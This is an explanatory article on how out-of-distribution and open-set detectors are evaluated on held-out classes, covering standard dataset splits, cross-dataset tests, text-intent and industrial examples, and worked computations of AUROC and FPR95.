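# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors on held-out classes with AUROC and FPR95

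## Why detectors are tested on classes held out of training

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, or classes, after training on labelled examples of each. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that belong to none of these classes. To test a detector, researchers commonly train a classifier on some classes of a labelled dataset (the known classes) and hold out the rest (the unknown classes). They then run the classifier on images of both kinds and check whether the detector can tell them apart. They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 50 percent for guessing and 100 percent for perfect separation, and the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall (FPR95), where lower is better.

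Detectors are needed because a classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on. A classifier trained on six animals (cat, dog, horse, cow, sheep and goat) will label a photograph of a raccoon as one of the six, and may assign that label a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the predicted digit received an average probability of 91 percent. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Open-Set Recognition* that forcing every object on the road into a training category could lead a self-driving car to make unsafe decisions.

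### From class outputs to a detection score

A neural network classifier computes one raw number for each known class in its last layer. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, negative ones included, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With K known classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

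p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

A detector gives each input a detection score, where a higher score means the input is more likely to belong to a known class. It rejects as unknown any input whose score falls below a threshold. The simplest detection score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the p_i. The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest z_i, without the softmax.

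Here are both scores for a classifier with three classes, on two images with made-up logits.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax probabilities | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 5, 3, 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867 | 5 |
| A raccoon | 2, 0, −2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867 | 2 |

Each of the raccoon's logits is three units lower than the cat's logit for the same class. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two images get identical probabilities, and no MSP threshold can separate them. An MLS threshold of 4 accepts the cat and rejects the raccoon.

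The example is contrived, but real networks behave similarly. Unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker internal activations than familiar ones, and softmax removes much of that difference, so Vaze and colleagues proposed using the logits directly. In the held-out-class results of *TriScore* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, MLS has a higher AUROC than MSP on three of four tests and a slightly lower one on the fourth (84.7 against 85.5 percent, on a split of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs). MSP remains the usual point of comparison. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which compares 21 detectors that work on top of an already trained classifier, calls it "the canonical baseline".

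### Counting right and wrong decisions

A fixed threshold puts every test image into one of four categories. The table below shows a hypothetical test with 100 known and 100 unknown images. Either group could count as "positive", and here it is the known one.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Unknown images | 30 false positives | 70 true negatives |

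The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of positives that the detector accepts. It equals true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives, or 90/100. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that the detector wrongly accepts. It equals false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives, or 30/100. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. A detector that accepts everything has a true-positive rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%, so neither rate means much alone.

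Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, depends on how many images of each kind are in the test. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a classifier that finds one of 100 positives and wrongly accepts none of 100,000 negatives. Its accuracy is 99.9 percent, although it rejects almost everything. The true- and false-positive rates each use a single row of the table, so the mix of known and unknown images does not affect them.

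### Two tasks and two habits of testing

Two research fields study this problem. In out-of-distribution detection, in the narrow sense, the system only decides whether to accept or reject an input. In open-set recognition, it must also name the correct class of each input it accepts. Vaze and colleagues formalise this as a model that returns a probability for each known class and a separate score for whether the input belongs to any known class. Both kinds of system should reject the raccoon, but if the six-animal classifier accepts a photograph of a dog and labels it "cat", that is an error only in open-set recognition.

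The line between out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition is blurry in practice. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) hold that an out-of-distribution detector should also not reduce the underlying classifier's accuracy, and they treat the two tasks as generally interchangeable for classification. The two tasks also share methods. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) lists MSP and its variants among the common baselines for open-set recognition, though MSP was introduced as an out-of-distribution detector.

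In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues gave open-set recognition its first formal definition, although face-recognition researchers already had test protocols with a reject option. They wrote that a classifier "must also support rejection", and they pointed to a flaw in support vector machines, the standard classifiers of the time. A linear support vector machine divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. They therefore defined the problem as finding a classifier that balances errors on the training data against "open space risk", the share of the region labelled positive that lies far from all known examples.

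Hendrycks and Gimpel studied the problem in neural networks. They established MSP as a baseline and scored it with AUROC. For images, they took their unknowns from outside the training dataset. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, had to reject photographs from a collection of scenes. MSP reached an AUROC of 95 percent on this test.

According to Yang and colleagues, the two fields later came to test differently: open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, whereas out-of-distribution researchers train on the whole of one dataset and take their unknowns from others. The founding papers do not fit this division neatly. Scheirer and colleagues took the target objects and training images from one collection, Caltech 256, and the unknown test images from another, ImageNet. Their second experiment, on faces, used a single collection,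 with 12 people as the known classes and 82 others as impostors. Hendrycks and Gimpel held out classes in their text experiments. They trained on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested on the other five, which gave an AUROC of 75 percent. Two similar splits of Reuters news stories gave 92 and 95 percent. According to Vaze and colleagues, the set of class splits that became standard for images dates from work by Neal and colleagues in 2018.

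### New classes and new appearances

The choice between these tests matters because an input can be unusual in more than one way. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, use the example of a vehicle's camera system that has learned to recognise cars in daylight. For this system, a bicycle is a semantic shift because its class is new, while a car at night is a covariate shift because only its appearance has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same.

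A detector should usually react to these differently. People want a classifier to keep recognising cars after dark, so rejecting every night-time photograph would be a fault in most applications. One exception, mentioned by Yang and colleagues, is medical imaging, where it may be safer to reject any image that differs from the training data, whatever it shows.

Semantic shift is hard to test for because it always comes with a change in appearance, and a detector may score well by reacting to that change. Cross-dataset tests make this worse, because two datasets can also differ in cameras, image processing and typical backgrounds. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how strongly a network trained on CIFAR-10 images responded at each of four successive stages. Held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced nearly the same early responses as known classes and diverged only at later stages.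 Photographs of house numbers from another dataset already produced very different responses at the early stages, which respond mostly to edges and texture. A detector could therefore reject the house numbers without using anything that distinguishes one class of object from another.

The main argument for holding out classes from the same dataset is that the known and unknown images come from one source, so the differences between them have more to do with what the images show. The control is imperfect because a class split doesn't remove regularities in the backgrounds. Ships, for example, tend to appear on water and deer among trees.

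### Held-out classes as stand-ins

Nobody can test a detector on everything it might encounter. If the known classes are six animals, the unknowns include every other animal, every vehicle, blank frames and objects that do not exist yet. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes modelling all possible unknown distributions as intractable. *Open Vision*, a project page from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), likewise states that "we cannot sample all possible negatives".

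Scheirer and colleagues accepted that a test has to include some unknown classes. Whoever builds the test must have images of these classes, so they are actually known and merely left out of training. They stand in for all other unknown classes. This substitution is easiest to defend when the expected unknowns are of the same kind as the held-out classes, as in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026). One of its datasets has 41 categories as known classes and eight other categories of organism as unknowns, with images of beads as a separate sort of unknown. A plankton survey will plausibly turn up organisms missing from the training list, and the held-out organisms are a reasonable sample of what those look like.

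Testing on held-out classes depends on the assumption that a detector's success on those classes predicts its success on classes that appear in neither the training data nor the test. Scheirer and colleagues compare this to the ordinary machine-learning practice of holding back some examples to estimate future accuracy. The procedures are similar, but holding back examples has a statistical justification that holding out classes lacks. Held-back examples are a random sample from the same source as the training examples, so the test error estimates the future error if future inputs also come from that source. People choose a dataset's classes, often for convenience, rather than sampling them at random from everything a camera might see. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the assumption holds, and the answer may differ from one application to the next.

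There is some support for using held-out classes to judge which detectors are better than others. Wang and colleagues ran methods from open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection on small class-split and cross-dataset tests, and found that methods that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other. Outlier exposure, a training method that adds a large set of extra images as examples of things to reject, was a notable exception. On their six small cross-dataset tests, it raised the average AUROC with the maximum logit score (MLS) from 94.4 to 98.6 percent. In a larger experiment on held-out bird species, it lowered AUROC on the easier species from 88.3 to 79.2 percent, and to 75.2 percent with a different set of extra images. Their explanation is that the extra images used in the small tests happened to resemble the unknowns in those tests. If so, the improvement on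 the small tests depended on which extra images were used.

The premise is weaker as a claim about how often a detector will fail. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 mislabelled images from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard test for classifiers. Each was labelled as one of the test's 1,000 classes but shows something outside them, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known images, every combination of classifier and detector they tried also accepted at least 51 percent of these unknowns. For the best conventional classifiers and detectors, the rate was 3.8 times that on NINCO, an earlier test with the same known classes but different unknown images.

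A class that the tester treats as unknown may still be familiar to the model. A raccoon is unknown to a classifier trained from scratch on only six other animals. But vision-language models learn from very large collections of captioned images, and can often recognise things outside any given list of classes. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Remains OOD?* that a predefined list therefore no longer settles what is unknown to such a model. They instead test recognition concept by concept, with a separate threshold for each model, so the same image can count as known to one model and unknown to another.

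## How a dataset is split into known and unknown classes

Any dataset with labelled classes can supply a class split, because the labels already show which images to keep from the classifier. For a dataset of M classes, the procedure is:

1. Choose K classes as the known classes. The remaining M − K are the unknown classes.
2. Remove every image of the unknown classes from the training data.
3. Train a classifier with K outputs on the images that are left.
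4. Run the classifier on test images from all M classes and record a detection score for each image.
5. Compute AUROC and FPR95 from the scores, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy from the known test images alone.
6. Choose a different K classes, train a new classifier and repeat. After several splits, average the results.

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of its ten classes, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. With six known classes, the classifier trains on 30,000 images, and the other 20,000 training images go unused. The evaluation uses all 10,000 test images, 6,000 from known classes and 4,000 from unknown ones. The known images have to be ones the classifier didn't train on, because networks tend to be more confident on their training images, which would make the known group look too easy to recognise. The unknown images could come from either the training or the test set,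 but by convention they come from the test set.

*Open Horizons* (2025), a comparison of three image networks, splits the dataset's ten classes in their original order. The first six (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog) are known, and the last four (frog, horse, ship and truck) are unknown. The code renumbers the known classes from 0 to 5 to match the classifier's six outputs and ignores the labels of the unknown images, so a frog and a truck both count as unknown. A fixed split is easy to reproduce, but this one is only one of 10!/(6! × 4!) = 210 ways to choose six known classes from ten, and the result is specific to that choice. Most of the protocols below average over several random splits because scores can vary considerably between them.

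Papers differ on whether the validation data, which researchers set aside for tuning, includes unknown classes. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) allows only known classes in validation, so the unknown ones first appear in the test. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) sets its thresholds using validation scores from both known and unknown classes. This doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't use a threshold, but any accuracy figure at the chosen threshold benefits from information that a deployed system would lack.

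### The standard image splits

The usual splits for images come from *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018). The paper is mainly about a new training method, which generates synthetic images just outside the known classes and teaches the classifier to treat them as one additional class. Neal and colleagues set up six tasks to test it. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, on each task for a plain classifier scored by MSP and for their method.

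| Task | Known classes | Unknown classes | MSP | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | the other 4 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 6 | the other 4 | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | the other 4 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 non-animal classes from CIFAR-10 | 10 animal classes from CIFAR-100 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 non-animal classes from CIFAR-10 | 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
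| TinyImageNet | 20 | the other 180 | 57.7 | 58.6 |

Every figure is an average over five random splits. Five is a small sample of the possible splits, since TinyImageNet alone allows about 10²⁷ choices of 20 known classes from 200. TinyImageNet has 500 training and 100 test images per class, so each split gives 10,000 training images, 2,000 known test images and 18,000 unknown test images.

Neal and colleagues added the last three tasks to cover greater openness, a difficulty measure based only on the numbers of known and test classes. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 combine two closely related datasets with the same tiny image size, taking the known classes from CIFAR-10 and the unknown classes from CIFAR-100. The rule about animals prevents overlap between the two sets of classes. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, for example, and it would make little sense to penalise a classifier for accepting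 a pickup truck as a truck. CIFAR-10 has four non-animal classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), so the rule makes the known classes the same in every split.

Later papers sometimes describe the tasks differently. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) describes the CIFAR+ protocols as drawing four known classes at random from CIFAR-10. It is therefore worth checking the class lists before comparing a recent CIFAR+10 score with an old one.

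One of the two numbers Neal and colleagues reported for their detectors was closed-set accuracy, the share of known test images that the classifier labels correctly with detection switched off. It shows whether a method improves detection by making the classifier worse. On CIFAR-10, closed-set accuracy was 80.1 percent for the plain classifier and 82.1 percent with the synthetic images, so the synthetic images improved detection without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

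The other metric was AUROC, which they preferred to accuracy or an F-score on the mixed test set. Those measures need a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how common unknown inputs will be, which nobody knows at training time. A poor score could therefore come from a detector that separates known from unknown inputs badly or from a badly chosen threshold. AUROC avoids this ambiguity by covering all thresholds, from one that rejects nothing to one that rejects everything. It measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but doesn't show how to choose a good threshold in practice.

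*TriScore* still uses these splits, with six known classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 20 on TinyImageNet, and adds a CIFAR-100 split with 50 known and 50 unknown classes. It reports both AUROC and FPR95, which can lead to different conclusions about which split is harder. MSP has a higher AUROC on the CIFAR-10 split than on the CIFAR-100 split (85.5 against 80.5 percent), which suggests that the CIFAR-10 split is easier. But its FPR95 is also higher on the CIFAR-10 split (70.4 against 54.9 percent), which suggests that the CIFAR-10 split is harder.

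### Splitting one dataset or adding another

A cross-dataset test treats all of a dataset's classes as known and takes the unknown images from other datasets. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) include both this design and class splits in their *OpenOOD* benchmark. For one cross-dataset test, they train a classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then test whether detectors can separate the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images from those of six other datasets, including CIFAR-100, handwritten digits, textures and scenes. The tester has to check for overlaps between the datasets. They removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images because they showed CIFAR-10 classes, and 1,305 images from the scene collection for similar reasons. A class split mostly avoids this work because the dataset's creators have already sorted its images into separate classes.

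When a single dataset is split into known and unknown classes, all the images come from the same source, but the classifier changes with each split. A cross-dataset test can use the same classifier with any number of sources of unknown images, but those images then differ from the known ones in both source and class.

Each class split needs a new classifier because an existing one has already learned from the classes that should be unknown. Deleting four outputs from a ten-class classifier would still leave features in its earlier layers that training shaped to tell frogs from horses, and a detector could use them. Five splits therefore require five rounds of training, plus five more for each alternative training method. Detectors that work on top of a finished classifier take less computation to compare because they can all share the same five networks. *Open Horizons* avoids most of the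 computation by training only the last layer on top of an existing network, although that network may have already been trained on the "unknown" classes.

Splitting a dataset by class also makes the test less realistic. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that it produces classifiers for non-standard, cut-down datasets. Nobody needs a classifier for six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas a cross-dataset test can use the same ImageNet classifier that people download.

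FPR95 can change greatly depending on whether the unknown classes come from the same dataset as the known ones or from a different domain. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on varied images without labels. They used eight datasets that each cover one narrow kind of image, such as satellite photographs, tissue samples, rocks or yoga poses. FPR95 was 1.09 percent on images from other domains and 81.21 percent on held-out classes from the same dataset. The features easily distinguish a satellite photograph from a yoga pose, but they carry little information about which kinds of land use the classifier was trained on.

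Classifiers trained on a single narrow dataset can have the opposite weakness. Yang, Kar and colleagues found that their FPR95 could exceed 50 percent even on images unrelated to the training data. They attribute this to the general look that all training images in such a dataset share. Because that look doesn't help tell the classes apart, training doesn't push the network to represent it, and the network then fails to detect when it is missing. A class split would never reveal this weakness, because its unknown images have the same look as the known ones.

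Wang and colleagues found that the same methods tend to do well under both designs, but their small tests used models trained on more varied images, such as those in CIFAR-10. The two designs seem most likely to give different results on narrow datasets.

### ImageNet splits with negative classes

Random splits of small datasets leave the similarity between known and unknown classes to chance. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) instead used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories, to choose classes from the 1,000 in ImageNet-1k. Their paper, *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, defines three splits with increasing similarity between the known and unknown classes.

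| Split | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same mixture | 164 of the same mixture |

The negative classes are a third group, which the standard small splits lack. The classifier sees them in training but only has to learn that they are not among the known classes. Other researchers call them "known unknowns", a term that Palechor and colleagues avoid because they find it confusing. Researchers hope that a classifier trained to reject the negative classes will also reject classes it has not seen.

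ImageNet's training images of the known and negative classes are split into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for validation. In P1, this gives 116,218 training images of dogs and 69,680 of other four-legged animals. The test set contains the 50 images per class from ImageNet's official validation set for the known, negative and unknown classes. Testers can therefore measure separately how well a detector rejects new images of the negative classes and images of the unknown classes.

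The splits also vary in how hard the known classes are to tell apart. In P1, the classifier must distinguish 116 kinds of dog but reject only things like vehicles and furniture. A plain classifier labelled 67.8 percent of the known test images in P1 correctly. The known classes in P3 are easier to tell apart (77.7 percent labelled correctly), but the unknown classes are much more similar to them.

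Palechor and colleagues compared the plain classifier with two ways of using negatives. The first adds an extra output for them, giving the classifier K + 1 classes. The second, the entropic open-set loss, keeps K outputs and trains the network to give every known class the same probability, 1/K, on negative images. Both made the classifier better at rejecting new images of the negative classes, but most of this advantage disappeared on the unknown classes.

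The entropic loss improved results more in P1 than in P3. After 120 passes through the training data, with the threshold set to accept 10 percent of unknown images, the plain classifier accepted and correctly labelled 54.9 percent of the known images in P1, compared with 66.7 percent with the entropic loss. In P3 the figures were 54.0 and 56.8 percent. The gain in P1 depended on how long the networks trained. When Palechor and colleagues used a validation measure to choose the stopping point, the plain classifier stopped after 20 passes and reached 66.4 percent, close to the 68.3 percent with the entropic loss.

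Van den Bergh and colleagues have since used the same splits to examine whether results on small tests predict results on large ones. The standard small splits divide all their classes into known and unknown, which leaves none to serve as negatives, so they took extra negative classes from CIFAR-100 for their small tests. Some methods that train the network to respond weakly to negatives did very well on these tests but worse than the plain classifier on ImageNet. They attribute this to negatives in the large splits that closely resemble known classes. When the network learns to respond weakly to one kind of hunting dog, it also responds more weakly to similar kinds that it is supposed to recognise.

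The extra-output method did not have this problem, and it gave the best results when combined with detection scores that account for the strength of the network's response. Palechor and colleagues got less favourable results with an extra output, but they used different training settings and detection scores. The failure of the other methods is a good reason not to rely on small splits when a method uses negatives, but it is weaker evidence about methods that don't use them.

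All three ImageNet splits are fixed, so scores are not averaged over random choices of classes, but a reader knows what kind of unknown each score refers to. Vaze and colleagues also chose the unknown classes in their Semantic Shift Benchmark deliberately, but its ImageNet version keeps all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as known and takes the unknown ones from the larger ImageNet collection.

### Withholding intents in text

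The same method works for any data with class labels. In text, the usual example is a chatbot that sorts messages by intent, meaning what the user wants done, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. When the intent is unfamiliar, the chatbot should ask a clarifying question or hand the user over to a person, because acting on the nearest familiar intent could do harm.

Researchers in intent classification usually fix the share of intents that are known. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) follow the common protocol: they make 25, 50 or 75 percent of the intents known, withhold the rest until the test, and repeat each setting with ten random seeds. Their datasets are CLINC150, with 150 intents from several domains; Banking77, with 77 banking intents; and StackOverflow, with 20 categories of programming question. At 50 percent, a CLINC150 classifier learns 75 intents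 and has to reject messages from the other 75. All the withheld intents share one label in the test, so the detector doesn't have to distinguish between them.

Rashwan and colleagues test on a mixture of withheld classes and other unknown messages. CLINC150 includes 1,200 messages that fit none of its intents, and they add these to every test, including those on banking and programming. A banking classifier therefore faces both withheld banking intents and general requests from another dataset, which are probably easier to reject. A single score for the mixture doesn't show how well the detector rejects each kind.

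Papers on intents also tend to report F1 scores rather than AUROC. F1 for the unknown group is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of unknown messages that the detector rejects) and precision (the share of rejected messages that really are unknown). Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, found that this score fell for every method they tested as the share of known intents rose. Their explanation is that an unknown message is more likely to resemble a known intent when there are more of them.

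That may be right, but F1 would fall even without crowding. Suppose a detector rejects 80 percent of unknown messages and 10 percent of known ones, on a test with equally many messages per intent. With a quarter of the intents known, 96 percent of the rejected messages are unknown, and F1 is 0.87. With three quarters known, there are fewer unknown messages to find and more known ones to reject by mistake, so precision drops to 73 percent and F1 to 0.76, although the detector's rejection rates, AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

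Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) give better evidence for crowding in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They kept the unknown messages fixed and found that detection got worse as they trained on larger subsets of the CLINC150 intents. As the number of known intents grew from 3 to 20, the distance in the network's internal representation between an unknown message and the centre of the nearest known intent shrank by 20 percent.

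Talur and colleagues also split the classes of SNIPS, a voice-assistant dataset with seven intents and about 2,000 messages per intent, and used the same metrics as the image tests. They treated five intents as known and two as unknown, and drew a new split for each of 20 runs. There are only 21 possible splits, so a tester could run them all. With five training messages per known intent, MSP had an average AUROC of 89.3 percent and an FPR95 of 33.1 percent, counting the unknown messages as positive.

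### Splits in industry and medicine

A random split makes sense when there is no reason to choose one class over another as known. In a specialist application, the task often determines which classes are known. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images of small objects falling past the camera of a prototype industrial sorting machine. It has 387 classes of food and 57 of other material, such as glass and stones. The classes include deliberately damaged items, and each image shows a different physical object.

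One of the four tasks that Krumpl and colleagues set is to sort 12 varieties of wheat. The classifier trains on about 83,000 images of these varieties, and the other 375 food classes are unknown. The same machine took all of these pictures against the same blue background, so appearance is much more tightly controlled than in a collection of web photographs. They also test the same classifier on the non-food classes (except six set aside for tuning), on photographs from four public datasets, and on synthetic images that imitate faults such as camera failure, which combines a class split with a cross-dataset test.

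Some detectors were little better at rejecting the public photographs than the unknown foods, or even worse, although landscapes and animals look nothing like grains of wheat. Averaged over all four tasks and two kinds of network, MSP had an AUROC of 81.0 percent on the photographs and 79.9 percent on the foods, while MLS had 69.4 percent on the photographs and 78.3 percent on the foods. This fits the finding of Yang, Kar and colleagues that classifiers trained on narrow data can fail to detect completely unrelated images. GRAM, a detector that also uses the network's intermediate layers, reached 99.99 percent on the photographs and 88.1 percent on the foods, so the network contained the information needed to reject the photographs even where its final outputs did not show it.

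Krumpl and colleagues repeated each task with three random seeds, keeping the same known varieties of wheat. The repeats show how much the score depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on the choice of classes. That may be enough for a factory that sorts exactly those varieties, but someone who wants to know how a detector would do on barley has to look at other splits.

Medical datasets often have so few classes that the split is coarse. *Beyond the Simplex* divides eight types of blood cell into four known and four unknown, and nine types of colon tissue into six known and three unknown, with five splits of each dataset. At the extreme, a tester can withhold one class at a time, as *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) does to test its classifier of human activities on sensor recordings. Its method's AUROC was 30 percent higher than that of the next best method when the withheld activity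 was dragging something, but a competing method's was 5 percent higher when it was riding a tram.

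## What the area under the ROC curve measures

AUROC, the metric used for most of the results so far, is the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots a detector's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The name comes from the Second World War, when radar engineers developed such curves for receivers that had to detect enemy objects.

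### Building the curve by hand

Suppose a test has five known images and four unknown ones, with these MSP scores:

- Known: 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55
- Unknown: 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40

Known images count as positive. The threshold starts above every score, so the detector rejects all nine images. The threshold then drops to each score in turn, and the detector accepts every image that scores at or above it.

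| Threshold | Newly accepted | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.98 | none | 0/5 | 0/4 |
| 0.98 | known | 1/5 | 0/4 |
| 0.95 | known | 2/5 | 0/4 |
| 0.90 | known and unknown | 3/5 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | known | 4/5 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | unknown | 4/5 | 2/4 |
| 0.55 | known | 5/5 | 2/4 |
| 0.50 | unknown | 5/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | unknown | 5/5 | 4/4 |

The ROC curve plots the last two columns, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. Each known image accepted moves the curve up by 1/5, and each unknown image accepted moves it right by 1/4. At 0.90 the detector accepts one of each together, so the curve moves diagonally. A perfect detector would accept all the known images before any unknown one, so its curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top, and the area under it would be 1.

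We can find the area here by cutting the plot into four vertical strips, each 1/4 wide. The curve rises from 2/5 to 3/5 across the first strip, so its average height there is 0.5. The other three strips have heights of 0.8, 1 and 1. The area is therefore (0.5 + 0.8 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.825, or 82.5 percent.

### Counting pairs

Each strip belongs to one unknown image, and its height is the share of known images that score higher than that image. The total area is therefore the share of known-unknown pairs in which the known image scores higher, with a tie counting as half a pair. Five known and four unknown images make 20 pairs. The unknown image at 0.90 scores below two known images and ties with a third, which adds 2.5 pairs. The one at 0.60 scores below four known images, and the other two score below all five. The total is 16.5 out of 20, which is 0.825 again.

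In general, for a known and an unknown input drawn at random,

AUROC = P(s_known > s_unknown) + ½ P(s_known = s_unknown).

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. In their example, a reader rated the brain scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The area under the curve and the share of normal-abnormal pairs ranked correctly, with ties counted as half, were both 0.893. They compare this share to a forced choice, in which the reader sees one normal and one abnormal scan and has to pick the abnormal one. AUROC is likewise how often a detector would pick the known image from a pair of one known and one unknown image if it chose the higher score and tossed a coin when the scores were equal.

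The pair count, 16.5 in the example, is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether the values in one group tend to exceed those in another. With n_k known and n_u unknown inputs, AUROC = U/(n_k n_u). A CIFAR-10 split with 6,000 known and 4,000 unknown test images has 24 million pairs, but a program can compute U without comparing every pair. It can rank all the scores from lowest to highest, give tied scores their average rank, and add up the ranks of the known inputs. If that sum is R, then U = R − n_k(n_k + 1)/2. In the example, the known images have ranks 3, 5, 6.5, 8 and 9, so U = 31.5 − 15 = 16.5.

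### What follows from the pair count

A detector whose scores are unrelated to whether an input is known will rank the known input above the unknown one half the time, so its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that gives every input the same score also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie. An AUROC below 0.5 means that unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) shows how an attacker could cause this by changing each pixel value of the unknown images by at most 1 percent of its full range to raise the classifier's confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the unknown images, the attack lowered AUROC from 0.877 to 0.106.

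An AUROC above 0.5 shows that the scores differ between the two groups, but not why. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that monitor AI agents in simulated environments. In its ordinary test, a disturbance begins partway through a run, and the detector should react to it. As a control, the benchmark applied the same "disturbed" labels to the later part of runs in which nothing had happened. One detector still had an AUROC of 0.812 on a moon-landing task, presumably because its scores drift as a run goes on. In a comparison that matched disturbed and undisturbed runs by time, its overall AUROC was 0.539. In cross-dataset image tests, too, a high AUROC may reflect a difference other than the one being tested.

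AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order, such as squaring every MSP or taking its logarithm, leaves it unchanged. It can therefore be used to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, such as MSP and MLS, but it doesn't show how far apart the scores are. In the attack paper's tests without an attack, a classifier of handwritten digits trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 92.7 percent with letters as the unknown images, yet its average confidence on the letters was 87.9 percent, which would be badly misleading if read as a probability of being right. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes a measure that penalises poor separation between the two groups of scores. Such a measure has to depend on the scale of the scores, which makes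 it harder to compare detectors that use different scales.

AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive, provided that the scores are negated when the groups are swapped, because the same pairs are still ranked correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP as the score when known images were positive and negative MSP when unknown images were. Swapping the groups without negating the scores turns an AUROC of 0.825 into 0.175, so a surprisingly low result is sometimes a coding mistake. FPR95 can change with the choice of positive group even if the scores are negated.

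AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unknown inputs in the test. If a tester includes ten copies of every unknown image, the number of pairs and the number of correctly ordered pairs both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. The area under a precision-recall curve, which some papers report next to AUROC, varies with this share. AUROC does depend on which unknown inputs are used, so replacing half of the frogs with trucks could change it a great deal.

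### Ties from rounded probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can create ties between scores that would differ in exact arithmetic. Suppose the largest logit exceeds its only serious competitor by 20 for one image and by 30 for another. The exact maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) are about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1. It does the same for any image whose top logit leads by more than about 17. In 16-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 8 is enough.

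Rounding scores erases the order among the most confident images. In the worked example, if every score of 0.90 or more became 1, the highest-scoring unknown image would tie with three known images instead of scoring below two of them and tying with the third. AUROC would drop from 0.825 to 0.775, even though the classifier had not changed.

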